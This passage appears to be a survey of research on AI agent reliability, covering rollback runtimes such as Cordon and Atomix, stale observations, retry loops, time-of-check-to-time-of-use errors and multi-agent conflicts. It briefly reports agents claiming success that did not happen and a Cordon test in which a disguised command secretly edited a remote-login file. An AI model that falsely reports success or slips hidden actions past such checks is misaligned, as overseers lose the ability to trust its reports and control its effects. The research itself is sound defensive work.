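*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the first method, which database researchers introduced in 1987 as the saga. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ that reverses it. If step j fails, the system runs C_{j−1}, …, C₁. In the paper's travel example, the agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin.

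The sequence contains no C_j because it assumes that a failed step had no effect. If the Cologne hotel made the reservation and only its response was lost, the system cancels everything else and leaves the traveller with a room in Cologne. Chang and Geng's experiments don't show how often this would matter, since they use planning problems, such as rearranging a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay.

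*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's actions so they can be checked together. It makes the agent's file changes in a shadow copy of the workspace, and later reads use that copy, so the agent sees its own work while the real files stay unchanged. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks all the changes and messages, along with a record of which result led to which action, and then either applies or discards everything.

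For local changes, this lets Cordon check an effect before it becomes real. In one test, an agent ran a helper command whose text looked harmless but which secretly added a line to a file controlling remote logins. The change showed up in the shadow copy, and Cordon blocked it. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the test before any harm, while defences modelled on existing products stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed those workflows around risks that appear only when several steps combine, which is where Cordon should do best, and they also wrote the versions of the competing defences. The test concerned forbidden actions, so it gives no evidence about retries after a timeout.

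After 15 deliberately failed runs, Cordon also restored the files exactly, in a median of 4 milliseconds, and every task could resume. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and none of the tasks could resume.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods according to the type of action. It delays file writes that it can buffer. It makes a hotel reservation at once because it can cancel the reservation later. It holds an email until the end and meanwhile gives the agent a stand-in response marking the email as queued.

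When a group of actions is complete, the program directing the agent seals it, and Atomix accepts no further additions. Each group has a number e that marks its place in the order of work. Each resource r, such as a customer's order, has a counter, frontier(r), which may rise to e only after every lower-numbered group that touches r has finished. The group can take effect only once frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource it read or changed. Before the group takes effect, Atomix also checks whether anything it read has changed version since, and if so cancels the group and starts it again. This closes the check-to-use gap between agents that all work through Atomix. It doesn't protect against a colleague editing the order directly, because that edit doesn't raise Atomix's version number.

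Mohammadi and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 on simulated retail customer service, injecting a fault into 30% of tool calls. In a separate test, they cancelled workflows partway through and counted the emails that should not have been sent.

| Approach | Tasks completed with no leftover effects | Wrongly sent emails, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 53% | 200 |
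| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Compensate afterwards, as in a saga | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

The first two approaches tied on completed tasks, with 30 tasks each. They differ on email because replaying a workflow from a saved state can send the message again. Reserving first also prevents wrong emails, but it took about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

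As with the verify-before-retry wrapper, the size of Atomix's advantage depends on the injected faults. At a 10% fault rate, Atomix completed 73% of tasks and the unprotected agent 27%. When faults arrived in bursts of three, at a similar overall rate, Atomix completed 67% and the unprotected agent 60%. The type of fault mattered as much. When the only fault was a lost acknowledgement, Atomix completed 63% and the unprotected agent 30%. When the only fault was redelivery, the unprotected agent completed 73% and Atomix 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Real networks often fail in bursts, so the result of 57% against 0% is probably close to the best case.

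### What the runtimes cannot undo

Compensation cannot erase what others have already seen. For example, a hotel that has received a reservation may charge a fee to cancel it. Holding an action back avoids this problem but only postpones the uncertainty about whether the action succeeded. When the runtime sends a held email, the call can still time out, and the runtime cannot tell whether the email was sent, just as the agent could not have if it had made the call itself. Cordon resends only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise it records the case for a person to audit or correct, accepting that the email may not have been sent in order to avoid sending it twice.

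A group with two irreversible actions can be left half finished. If the first email goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix can't recall the first. It stops and records which email was sent. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no layer above the tools can prevent this unless the outside services support committing together, which ordinary mail servers don't.

Both runtimes also depend on knowing what each tool does. They can't hold back an action that bypasses them, and Atomix relies on developers to label each tool correctly. In 200 trials with an email tool wrongly labelled as reversible, 17 messages got through. In another 200 trials, the labels left out some of the resources a tool touches, and 66 conflicting changes got through.

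Holding actions back complicates the agent's own checks. If an agent looks in the sent folder after Atomix has queued its email, it will find nothing and may try to send the email again. If it instead takes "queued" to mean "sent" and tells the user so, it will have reported a false success if the email is later cancelled. The harness would have to make the agent wait for the final outcome before reporting.

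If Cordon crashes while a command is running, it can't determine how far the command got, so it asks for a manual review instead of continuing or rolling back by itself.

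## Experiments that show agents out-of-date observations

In the experiments so far, the agent was unsure about its own write. An agent can also be wrong about the rest of its surroundings because it relies on an old observation of them. To measure the harm, researchers either alter the agent's observations without changing the world, or change the world and check whether the agent notices.

### One old description in a household game

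Xiao and colleagues gave an agent stale or missing observations in ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a household. The agent used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and first played each task normally. The researchers then replayed the task and, a quarter of the way through, either removed one observation or replaced it with one from one or two actions earlier. Later observations were accurate.

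On 75 tasks that the researchers had not used to develop their method, the agent succeeded 81% of the time with accurate descriptions, 68% when one description was one step old, and 60% when it was two steps old. A single description that was two steps old therefore reduced the agent's successes by about a quarter.

With the description missing, the agent succeeded in 72% of tasks, more than with either stale version. The gap between 72% and 60% is only nine tasks, so some of it may be chance, but a plausible reason is that an agent told the observation is unavailable knows it lacks information, while an old description looks current. LIMBO's agents likewise made fewer duplicates with no read-back than with a lagging one.

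*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 study of agents that answer questions by searching for facts, found a similar difference. It took runs in which the agent had answered correctly, replaced one essential search result, and let the agent continue with accurate tools. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually failed to notice evidence that was wrong but well written.

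Even so, 87.5% of the 3,175 altered runs ended with the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. One likely reason is that the facts in these questions don't change, so a later search can correct an earlier one, and the model may have learned the answer in training. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the agent has to find out where things are in each house.

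In 54.8% of the runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. A person who checks only the answers will therefore not learn that one of the sources was wrong.

### Looking again can rescue a run or ruin it

To test whether looking again helps an agent with an out-of-date observation, Xiao and colleagues stopped a run up to four actions after the altered description and continued it twice from the same point. In only one continuation, the harness issued the game's "look" command and showed the agent the result. The model always chose its most likely next word, so any difference in the outcome came from the extra look.

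The researchers call a task a rescue if it succeeds only with the look, and a harm if it succeeds only without it. The average effect of looking is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so it can be small even when looking rescues and harms many tasks.

The first test covered 93 tasks that the agent had completed in its original run. When the description was accurate, an immediate look lowered success by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 11.8). When the description was two steps old, an immediate look raised success by 7.5 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 3.2 to a gain of 18.3, so the benefit could be chance. There is better evidence that a look affects stale runs more favorably than accurate ones, with a difference of 14 points (interval 2.2 to 24.7).

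The loss on accurate runs needs some care. The researchers had selected tasks that the agent could already complete, so a look could only make those runs worse. When they added the 13 tasks that the agent had originally failed, the results for all 106 were:

| Description the agent had seen | Rescues | Harms | Net change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Two steps old | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

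In a separate group of 100 tasks, the net changes were zero and +4 points, so the harm to accurate runs is less certain than the first result suggests. Ten tasks in the stale runs failed after the agent received exactly the information it lacked, and this harm is easier to overlook.

To find out why looking helps, the researchers then compared the normal look with a look whose result they hid from the agent, and with a request to reconsider the plan without looking. The table gives the change in success on 67 tasks.

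| What the harness did | Accurate description, immediately | Description two steps old, four actions later |
|---|---|---|
| Looked and showed the result | −9.0 points | +13.4 points |
| Looked and hid the result | −6.0 points | +10.4 points |
| Asked the agent to replan | −14.9 points | +1.5 points |

The normal look rescued ten tasks, and the hidden look rescued eight of the same ten, so most of the benefit did not come from the new information. This is not very surprising, because by then the agent had taken four more actions and read four accurate descriptions. The hidden look may have helped by interrupting an unproductive course of action. But interruption alone does not fully explain the benefit, because the request to replan also interrupted the agent and barely helped.

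### Deciding when to look

Because a look can do harm, Xiao and colleagues built a rule that decides when to use one. It relies on three simple statistical models, which they fitted to the paired runs. The models use signs such as repeated actions, actions without effect and a lack of new information. They estimate the probability that the agent has seen a faulty description, the probability p₀ that the task succeeds without a look and the probability p₁ that it succeeds with one. The rule then calculates

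u = (1 − p₀)p₁ − λp₀(1 − p₁).

The first term is large when the agent is likely to fail without a look and succeed with one, and the second is large when the reverse is true. The weight λ sets how much worse it is to cause a failure by looking than to miss a chance to prevent one. With λ = 1, the formula reduces to p₁ − p₀, the expected gain from looking. The researchers used λ = 2, so the agent may skip a look even when it would raise the chance of success. For example, if p₀ is 0.7 and p₁ is 0.8, then u = 0.24 − 2 × 0.14 = −0.04, and the agent continues without looking.

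The harness looks only if u is at least zero, the estimated probability of a faulty description is at least 87.6% and the estimated probability of failure is at least 5.2%. It checks these conditions after one, two and four actions, and looks at most once.

On the 75 held-out tasks, the rule raised success from 60% to 69% when the description was two steps old, fixing nine failures and causing two. It fixed only one failure when the description was one step old and one when it was missing. It never triggered a look after an accurate description. Across all four conditions, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%.

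A simpler rule that only detected suspicious runs, and looked about as often, gained 2 points overall. The difference between the two rules could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that predicting the effect of a look works better than detecting suspicious runs. It also tested only one model in one game. A larger model might cope better with an extra description, which would leave less reason to limit looks.

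### Failing to notice that nothing happened

An agent can also ignore an accurate observation. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents notice that an action had no effect. In one example, an agent has to tell two colleagues that their old passwords were invalid. It writes to Mike, then clicks on Mark's name, but the screen still shows the conversation with Mike. If the agent assumes that the click worked, it sends Mark's password to Mike.

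The researchers built such cases from recorded runs. They found the step where the agent switched to another person's conversation, replaced the next screen with the previous one and asked a model for its next action. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the response accounted for the unchanged screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to in 21% of cases, GPT-4o in 39% and two Llama models in 56%. When the history contained repeated actions that the agent should have abandoned, the judged failure rates ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

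These models are now old, and the rates are approximate because o4-mini agreed with human judges on only 76% of a 160-case sample. The scoring also makes the test look more clear-cut than it is, because an unchanged screen can mean either that the click failed or that the screen is out of date, and the agent can't tell which from the screen alone. Sending the password is unsafe either way, so the right response is to look again or retry the click.

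Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, use the term "belief inertia" for a similar habit in agents that act in simulated physical environments. These agents overlook feedback and repeat ineffective actions. The paper's remedy is to have the agent predict the result of an action, compare the prediction with what happens and then update its beliefs.

An experiment with a mechanical puzzle suggests how much such repetition can hurt an agent's performance. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), GPT-4o had to open a simulated lock while a program sometimes reported the opposite of what an action had done. Moderate rates of false reports improved its success. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) describes the gain as up to 2.85 times and attributes it to fewer loops of repeated actions. False information is a poor remedy, but the result fits the one from the hidden look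 in ALFWorld, where an agent also benefited from a disruption that gave it no better information.

### Why small models repeat a call that failed

Gumaan studied the loops themselves. A harness normally adds a failed call and its error message to the model's input, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the call. To test this, Gumaan compared how likely a model was to write the same call before and after the harness recorded the failure. If a is the call, C the earlier input and o the error message, the corrective gain is

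G = ln P(a | C) − ln P(a | C, a, o).

A positive G means that the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. In six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, G was negative. It averaged about −1.03 per token of the failed call, which multiplies the odds of each token by e^1.03 = 2.8. When Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

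Agents probably repeat failed calls because language models tend to copy text from their input. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. More detailed error messages made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. An error message that quoted the failed call made repetition slightly more likely.

In a further test, one of these models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, worked through 24 office tasks by itself under different harnesses.

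| What the harness does after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the error | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Prevents the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
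| Deletes the call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failure was the worst option because it gave the model exactly the same input as before. The model always produced its most likely output, so it usually made the same mistake again. With some randomness in its outputs, it would probably have repeated the mistake less often.

The harnesses that reduced repetition most did not lead to more solved tasks. Instructing the model not to repeat calls raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition could have been due to chance. Many of the model's failures had other causes, such as writing prose where the harness required a call.

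It is unclear whether these results apply to large models. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and a line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan does not treat it as a prediction. In LIMBO, the frontier models nearly always checked before repeating a write that had timed out, so copying is unlikely to explain their duplicate writes.

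The errors in Gumaan's study were also definite, such as a missing argument, so repeating the same call could never work. After a timeout, however, the right response is to resend the identical request with the same idempotency key, and a harness that blocks every repeated call would prevent this.

*The Cost of Failure* (2026) measured how failed steps in an agent's history affect whole-task success in ALFWorld. Inserting one failed step lowered success by 4 to 5 points compared with a matched run, and inserting three lowered it by 8 to 9. Old errors can therefore lower success just by staying in the history.

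### Cleaning the history while the error remains

Harnesses often shorten or rewrite an agent's history to save space or to hand a task to another agent. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the harness corrects the history but leaves the error in the world.

In the first experiment, an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. The researchers froze 319 such runs and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue each one from four versions of its history. The wrong value stayed in the grid every time. The table gives the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that the models got right.

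| Version of the history | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With an added note that says nothing useful | 51% |
| With an added note that gives the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The truthful note and the rewritten history both contain the correct value, but rewriting the history led to worse results than making no edit. A model may not return to an entry that its history shows as finished, but this explains at most part of the loss. Most of the loss came from other entries, and the researchers don't know why. The two conditions also differed in more than truthfulness, since the note was a message from the user and the rewritten entry appeared as the agent's own action.

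The second experiment is closer to the problem of unreliable acknowledgements. The researchers stopped agents in AppWorld just after a write to the database. They then changed the receipt, the database or both, so that the receipt reported success or failure and the write was present or absent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there in 1,040 runs over 65 kinds of task.

| Receipt | Tasks completed, write absent | Tasks completed, write present |
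|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

A false report of success lowered performance by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. Six of the eight models tested showed the same pattern at the stricter statistical threshold. GPT-4o mini was the clearest exception, because it sent the request again in more than half of its runs regardless of what the receipt showed.

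The false failures also caused duplicates. In the 40 kinds of task where the write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt and in 4% after a true success receipt. Frontier models in LIMBO duplicated 8% of writes after a misleading 500 error. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap. A 500 error leaves open whether the write happened, but this receipt included the words "no application data was changed", so an agent that believed it had no reason to check.

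These results are compatible with those on retry loops. A failed step that changed nothing can distract the agent, and a harness can safely reduce it to a short description. But the agent needs to know about a mistake that is still in the database. A harness should therefore check whether an error's effects are gone before removing the error from the history.

### Changes in the middle of a task

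*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment during the task, whereas the experiments above edited what the agent read or restored an earlier database. In one example, an agent has to buy the cheapest flight, and the prices change after it has chosen one. The test has 227 tasks of this kind. Some become impossible, and the agent should then say so.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of the tasks. No model reached 50%, even when the researchers gave each one eight attempts and counted any success. Newer models would probably do better, and the tasks are difficult for other reasons too. But the researchers also tested four of the models without the mid-task changes, and all four did better, so the changes account for part of the difficulty. The ranking of the models also changed, so a test in a fixed environment is a poor guide to which model will cope with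 a changing one.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring errors. In some runs, agents kept following the old plan and repeated the same calls without checking the current state. In others, they misunderstood why a call had failed, for example by treating a new restriction as a technical fault. In still others, they adapted correctly but never checked the result, as when an agent moved supplies to where they were needed but did not notice that there were still too few. Agents handled simple changes such as a deadline passing well, but did much worse when one failure led to others.

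The researchers then trained a small model on successful runs, which another model had edited to remove blind retries and add checks after each change and at the end. Training on the edited runs raised the small model's score from 11% to 25%. Training on the unedited runs raised it almost as much, to 23%, but that version averaged 33 calls per task, compared with 15 for the version trained on edited runs. The editing therefore mainly reduced wasted calls.

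STT-Arena does not run in real time, so a model is not penalized for thinking longer. Other tests let time pass while the model thinks. In *Gaia2* (2026), from Meta, events in a simulated set of consumer apps continue whether or not the agent acts. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) includes a cinema booking task in which seats sell out while the model is working.

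*ROAR* (2026) tests agents in multiplayer shooting games. The game and each agent run as separate processes. The game advances at a fixed interval, numbers each new observation and applies each agent's latest action. Each agent takes the newest observation, thinks and sends its action. If the game advanced every 0.1 seconds and the model took three seconds to answer, its action would be based on an observation 30 steps old.

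Waiting before retrying an uncertain write, such as a charge, makes a duplicate less likely. When the scene is changing, though, an agent should act sooner, because its view of the scene gets older while it thinks.

### Knowing how much time has passed

An agent needs to know how old an observation is to judge whether it is still accurate. A language model has no clock, and its input normally looks the same whether the last message arrived a minute or a month ago. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models know when to check again. Its 76 scenarios range from stock prices, which change within seconds, to published regulations, which rarely change. Each conversation ends with a question, such as whether a flight booking still stands, that the agent could answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool. The researchers varied the time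 before that question and asked people which response they would prefer.

Each model's score was the average of two percentages: how often it called a tool when people wanted a new check, and how often it answered directly when they did not. A model that always checks gets 100% and 0%, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, models scored close to 50%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Prompting models to consider the time helped most of them only a little, while further training on people's preferences worked better.

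The models were from 2025, and the score measures agreement with people, who can also misjudge how quickly something changes. Still, the small gain from timestamps suggests that knowing the time isn't enough. *ChronoState* (2026) gives the model the elapsed time as a hidden numerical signal instead of text, so that it can judge whether an old state is still usable.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) found the same gap in newer models. In one of the test conversations, a user books a medical check-up for May 6 and saves notes on how to prepare, including fasting. On June 5 the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The researchers collected 940 responses from five models to questions like this, changing only the date and how the model learned it.

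The models reliably called a clock tool when the date was missing. Many then noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but still told the user to prepare for it. Putting the current date in the prompt reduced this error, and it disappeared when the harness included a statement that the appointment's date had passed. A harness can easily compare two dates, so there is little reason to leave the comparison to the model.

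Even then, models often made the different mistake of assuming that the check-up had taken place. The conversation showed only that the date had passed. The user might have missed or moved the appointment, so the agent would have had to ask.

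## Tests on state that changes between the look and the act

An agent can read the current state correctly and still go wrong because the state changes before it acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and programmers encountered it in file systems long before language models existed. A program would check that a user was allowed to open the file with a certain name, then open the file with that name. Between the two steps, someone could attach the name to a different file.

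Operating systems offer two remedies. A program can open the file first and run its checks on the open file, which remains the same file even if its name is reassigned. Or it can use a single system call that does the check and the action together. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) explains that web browsers have no general equivalent, because an outside program cannot stop a page from changing while it decides what to do.

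The gap is also much longer for agents, because the model takes time to choose an action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the resulting action (range 3.2 to 13.2). A web page can change in that time. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads shortly after the article and covers part of the area where a reader would click to continue. A person notices the advertisement, but an agent that has already chosen where to click may open it.

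### When the same action has a different target

Jiang and colleagues define the error formally. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it and s_u the state when the action lands. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The error occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u ∧ Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The second condition is the important one because most changes to a page do not affect the agent's target. But a click at a fixed point on the screen may land on "Continue reading" at the time of the check and on "Subscribe" six seconds later.

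The definition is harder to apply to a purchase. The "Buy" button is the same button at $500 and at $700, so the condition holds only if the price counts as part of what the action refers to. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* avoids this difficulty by defining a stale action as one that is no longer valid when it is executed, which also covers an expired code. However, validity depends on the task, so a program can only estimate it.

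### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on five real websites and on nine pages they had built to change on a fixed schedule while the agent was thinking. Each agent failed either all the cases of a given kind or none of them.

| Kind of change | Built cases | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves to another advertisement; a late advertisement pushes an item down | eBay and Amazon homepages | 7 of 10 |
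| Data | A ticket price rises; a rising share price falls; an item sells out; an auction passes the user's limit | Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap, Google Sheets | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password expires; a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) times out | None | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that survived the layout changes, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, specify a particular page element, such as a link or button, and the browser finds it even if it has moved. If the element has disappeared, the action usually fails with an error instead of landing on something else. Acting on an element resembles the file-system remedy of holding on to the open file instead of its name. The other seven agents click at screen coordinates. One of them, Midscene, reads the page's structure but still failed every layout case, so what an agent acted on mattered more than what it read.

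Neither method helps when a price changes. In the ticket case, the user tells the agent to buy if the price is at most $600. The agent sees $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent presses the button. The agent has pressed the right button, and the limit exists only in its reasoning. To enforce the limit, the agent would have to send it with the request, as in a conditional write, so that the seller's server could refuse the sale. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds.

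An expiring code can cause repeated failures. The agent reads the code, thinks for too long and submits it after it has expired. The site rejects it and issues a new one, and the agent is too slow again. If its thinking time always exceeds the code's lifetime, it will never log in. If it is fast enough with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average, and the site may lock the account before it succeeds. Unlike retry loops after a lost response, these loops occur even when every error message is accurate and prompt.

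The results show what happens when a page changes at a bad moment, not how often that occurs. Some cases were also unusually harsh. On the ticket site built for the tests, the page after the purchase button did not show the new price, though a real checkout would usually show it before payment. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, the agent had to report a price that changes every few seconds, so almost any answer was out of date by the time it arrived, and a person would often have failed too.

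### Thinking again or updating the action

In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested what an agent should do when the screen changes while it is thinking. They ran simple tasks on a screen that waited for the agent and on one that kept moving. An agent using the open model Qwen3.8-27B clicked a moving balloon successfully every time on the waiting screen. When the balloon moved at 8 pixels per second, the agent failed every time, even though it answered within the time limit.

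They then compared three responses to a change: keeping the original action, running the model again on a new screenshot, and changing only the click position or the typed code. The table gives successes in 100 runs.

| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
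| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again more than doubled the response time, so a balloon that kept moving had moved away again by the time the agent clicked. At 2 pixels per second, the agent went from always succeeding to always failing. Rerunning the model worked only when the screen changed once and then stayed still, which also explains why an agent can recover from one expired code but not from a series of them.

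The update took about a thousandth of a second because it did not call the model. But Chen and Wang wrote a separate update method for each task, and a method that changes only a position or a code cannot help when the right action itself changes. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reversed while the agent was thinking, so the agent had to decide again.

### Gaps between tool calls

The same problem arises when an agent reads something with one tool and acts on it with another. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that need at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 of them vulnerable, meaning that an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it has not changed. They did not change anything during the tasks, so the result shows how many tasks allow this error but not how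 often it occurs.

In tests with GPT-4o, rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference plans and 14% in the agent's own plans. Merging two calls into one tool worked much better, cutting the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

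A merged tool runs the second call before the model can consider the first result. It suits a fixed rule, such as booking a room if it is free, but not a task in which the agent must read an email to decide whether to pay a bill.

With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans (83%) that were vulnerable. The most likely explanation is that the 12% includes only the runs that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight runs, and eight is 12% of 66. In that case, the number of detected runs fell from eight to five, and both percentages exclude most of the vulnerable runs.

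### Agents that share the same state

Often the change comes from another agent. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded two agents working on the same group of servers, where a bad update had put three services on a faulty version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service, while Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of them, using whatever version that service was running.

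1. Agent A lists the services and finds the three faulty ones.
2. At 4.5 seconds, agent B reads the version of its service, which is still faulty.
3. At 6.1 seconds, B creates the copy with the faulty version.
4. At 8.2 seconds, A repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the copy was faulty and would have caused trouble once it received customers' traffic. A's final check listed the copy, but A judged it to be outside its task. The copy would have been sound if either agent had finished before the other started. In database terms, the outcome was not serializable, because it did not match the result of running the agents one at a time in either order. Stricter read guarantees would not have helped, because every read was current when the agent made it. The agents also did not edit the same records.

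Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of conflicting tasks and ran each pair ten times under several coordination methods, using the model DeepSeek v4 flash. The table shows the server example and the average speed over all ten pairs.

| Method | Time in the server example | Final state | Average speed, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong | About 1.5 |
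| Lock whatever an agent has read | 53.1 s | Correct | 1.04 |
| Cancel and restart after a conflict | 63.7 s | Correct | 0.93 |
| Notify the other agent, which repairs its work | 32.8 s | Correct | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locking gave almost no speedup because agents read widely before they write, so each soon waited for something the other had locked. Restarting discarded minutes of work and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn. With notification, B learned that the version it had read was out of date and corrected only that part of the copy. In five of the 100 runs, an agent wrongly decided that a notice did not matter. The method also needs a way to undo each action, so an agent must wait to send an email or make a payment until the agents ahead of it in the agreed order have finished.

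These pairs of tasks were designed to conflict, and conflicts may be much rarer in ordinary use. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* found stale generation, in which another agent changes a value while the model is still writing its answer, in 1%, 35% and 100% of runs in three workflows. The 100% was guaranteed because that workflow made both agents read the same document before either wrote to it. The paper also searched 600 recorded runs from a public collection and found no cases. But few of those runs had agents reading and writing a shared record, and the software could not convert the collection's other 642 runs, so the search is weak evidence about systems that do share records.

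The same paper tested whether the outdated value mattered by giving agents the current one and comparing their decisions. A reviewing agent decided differently in all 43 cases and an engineering agent in 18 of 33. An agent writing a definition that did not depend on the document gave the same answer in all 100 cases. Counting stale reads therefore overstates the number of wrong decisions.

A system can refuse a write if anything the agent read has changed since. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a service that does this by logging each agent's reads. In a planning task, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated view without the check, and none of 638 did with it. But when each agent wrote its own part, the results were equally coherent whether the agents had seen fresh or stale information. When all the agents wrote in one shared text, 100% of results contained contradictions with the check, compared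 with 85.6% without it. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including conflicting ones, whereas without it later writes erased some contributions.

Estimates of how many tokens such checks add also vary. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* measured about 8% more tokens in one workflow and no clear increase in the others, far below Lyu and colleagues' 83%. The difference comes largely from how often agents conflict and how much work a conflict discards. Lyu and colleagues' test had nearly one restart per run, and each restart discarded an agent's entire task. In a separate test with short tasks, an agent whose write was refused had to repeat only about one answer.

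### Checking again just before the action

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, has the harness look for changes immediately before it acts:

1. When the agent observes the page, a monitor starts recording changes to its structure, text, important attributes and element sizes.
2. The monitor keeps recording while the model decides what to do.
3. Just before the action, the harness reads the record.
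4. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the harness cancels it and alerts the user.

OpenAI's sample browser agent was run ten times on each of the 14 cases, with and without a check for page changes before it acted. Without the check, the agent failed every case at least once. With it, the agent never acted on a changed page, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer. A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no difference, because the model still chose its action from the old observation.

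The gap between the check and the action is about 0.13 seconds, about 77 times shorter than ten seconds of thinking. To test this gap, Jiang and colleagues timed page changes to fall near the end of the agent's thinking, which took 10 to 15 seconds. The agent acted on a changed page in 2 of 1,000 runs when the change came at a fixed time and in 3 of 1,000 when it came at a random time. If thinking times were spread evenly over those five seconds, up to 0.13/5 = 2.6% of the changes would have landed in the gap. The observed rate was about a tenth of that, probably because thinking times were less regular than assumed.

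The perfect score covers only wrong actions, so it doesn't show whether the agent completed its tasks. An agent that is too slow to use a login code still can't log in, and the user just gets an alert. Pages that change constantly are a bigger problem because almost any recorded change cancels the action, even one far from the target. If such changes occur at random, every five seconds on average, and the agent thinks for ten seconds, its chance of acting is e^(−10/5), or about 14% per attempt. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that routine ad updates can cause needless alerts.

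Xu's check for desktop agents compares screenshots instead. It checks the area around the click, then the whole screen and the list of open windows, in under 0.1 seconds. It cancelled no actions in 30 ordinary runs, but 30 runs cannot rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 10%. The desktops in those runs also had little changing on screen. The check cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the click area change. On a full HD screen, that is a square of only about 64 by 64 pixels, so a small animated advertisement could stop the agent.

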